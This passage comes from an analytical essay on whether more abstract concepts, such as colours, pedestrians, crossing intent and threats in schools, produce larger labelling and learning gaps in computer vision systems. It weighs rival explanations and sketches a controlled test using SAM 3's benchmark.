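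Harm does not rise steadily down the table. The one death that investigators traced to a system's own errors involved a person crossing a road, a concept at the table's middle level, while the X-ray results come from stored images. In both crashes and most of the school-bus incidents, the software or people acting on a label caused much of the trouble, so those cases provide little evidence of how hard the concept was to learn.

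Implementation gaps appear at every level, while clear specification gaps become more common from pedestrians upwards. At the two highest levels, people labelled something easier to observe in place of what they wanted. The table therefore gives some support to the claim that specification gaps grow with abstraction, but much less to the claim that implementation gaps do.

But the table has only eight cases, and most attracted attention because something had gone wrong. When a system handles an abstract concept well, that doesn't lead to a crash investigation or a lawsuit, so the table can't show how often systems succeed with such concepts.

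### Other explanations

Rarity explains many of the errors. Detectors missed children far more often than adults, although a child is no more abstract a concept than an adult. SAM 3's medical score rose tenfold after ten examples of each class. Real guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, and so would a detector for a simple object that was equally rare. Rarity can't explain everything, though, because pedestrian detectors also did worse on people with straight arms, who were the majority.

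Missing context is harder to separate from abstraction. If abstraction means dependence on things the sensor doesn't measure, then missing context is the same explanation under another name, and the claim is partly true by definition. Its empirical content lies in how large the effect is. Suppose a share η of the cases that look identical to a sensor belong to a concept. Any program that uses only that sensor must then be wrong about at least

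min(η, 1 − η)

of those cases. If 30 in 100 people who look alike at a kerb are about to cross, the program gets at least 30 wrong. If only one in 100 is about to cross, it can get as few as one wrong. "Intends to cross" is equally abstract in both places, but the smallest possible error differs by a factor of thirty.

This definition also causes trouble at the bottom of the scale. The blue card came out grey because surface colour depends on light the camera doesn't measure separately, so colour is less simple than its place at the lowest level suggests. At higher levels, engineers can sometimes supply the missing context. With a map and a planned route, a car can identify which traffic light applies to it, although the concept stays just as abstract.

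Sometimes people leave the context out of the labels without noticing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. Its example is a navigator who assumes the Earth is flat, knows only the distances to the two poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. If both shrink together, the navigator is missing the concept of depth. The method looks for similar contradictions between the labelled concepts and the features inside a network. In simulations, the paper's measure distinguished the round Earth from the flat one, while an ordinary measure of similarity did not. A dataset of collapsed lungs without treatment labels would be a natural place to try the method.

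The label can also be a *proxy*, which marks something that usually accompanies the purpose rather than the purpose itself. A mention of a collapsed lung in a report stands in for a patient who needs help, and a gun shape stands in for a threat. Labellers tend to need proxies for abstract concepts because an image doesn't show what a doctor has already done or what someone plans to do. Proxies are also convenient at the lowest level of abstraction, as when researchers labelled photographs by the colour name they had searched for.

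In the X-ray experiments, a coding agent changed the training to discourage reliance on chest drains, and the network became much better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without drains. Because the concept of a collapsed lung was equally abstract before and after the change, much of the gap must have come from how the researchers had trained the network.

The seriousness of an error affects how much harm the gap does more than how large the gap is. If a shop's software calls a blue dress purple, a customer may return the dress, while the same error rate in a pedestrian detector could kill someone. Seriousness can also change the gap indirectly, because makers choose how cautious a system should be. Many of Omnilert's false alerts may result from its choice to flag anything that could be a firearm, in which case they would not by themselves show that guns are hard to recognise.

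These explanations tend to apply to the same cases. A threat in a school is rare, depends on unseen context, needs a proxy and is harmful to misjudge, while a colour name usually has none of these features. Because of this overlap, the cases appear to support the claim strongly but can't show that abstraction is responsible.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would apply concepts from all five levels to the same images. For street scenes, these could include "wearing red", "traffic light", "pedestrian", "has the right of way" and "intends to cross". Later video could show who crossed, though crossing is only a proxy for what the person intended. The test would also need many concepts at each level, because with only one, any other difference between the concepts could explain the result. People who hadn't seen the scores would rate how abstract each concept was.

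The researchers would then have to control for rival explanations. Each concept would need a similar number of training examples, including rare ones, and errors of the same kind would have to count equally. Several people would judge each case without seeing the annotation rules, and their answers would estimate the intended concept. Trained labellers would apply the rules to the same cases, and their answers would estimate the specified concept. The researchers could then measure the specification and implementation gaps separately and compare both with human disagreement.

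They would also need test images that separate a concept from its usual signs. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, warns that an observer who relies on examples may misjudge which concept a network has learned. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Räz suggests combining several inspection methods and using synthetic datasets, which could, for example, show the tube without the aeroplane. He expects this to solve the problem only to some extent.

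Neither of the large studies meets these conditions. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the same people and models for every level, but their levels measure the breadth of a comparison, and their task has no annotation rules that could be wrong. Carion and colleagues cover far more concepts and report a human score for each group of phrases, but the groups differ in more than abstraction. Their annotators could also reject phrases as ambiguous, which probably removed some of the most abstract ones.

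Part of the test would take fairly little work, because Meta has released SAM 3's benchmark. Researchers could ask people to rate a sample of its 207,000 phrases for abstraction, then check whether SAM 3 falls further behind people on more abstract phrases after accounting for how often each phrase occurs in the training data. This would cover colours, everyday objects and things that people define by their function. Testing rights of way and intentions would need new data, because the benchmark includes only phrases that annotators could match to something visible.
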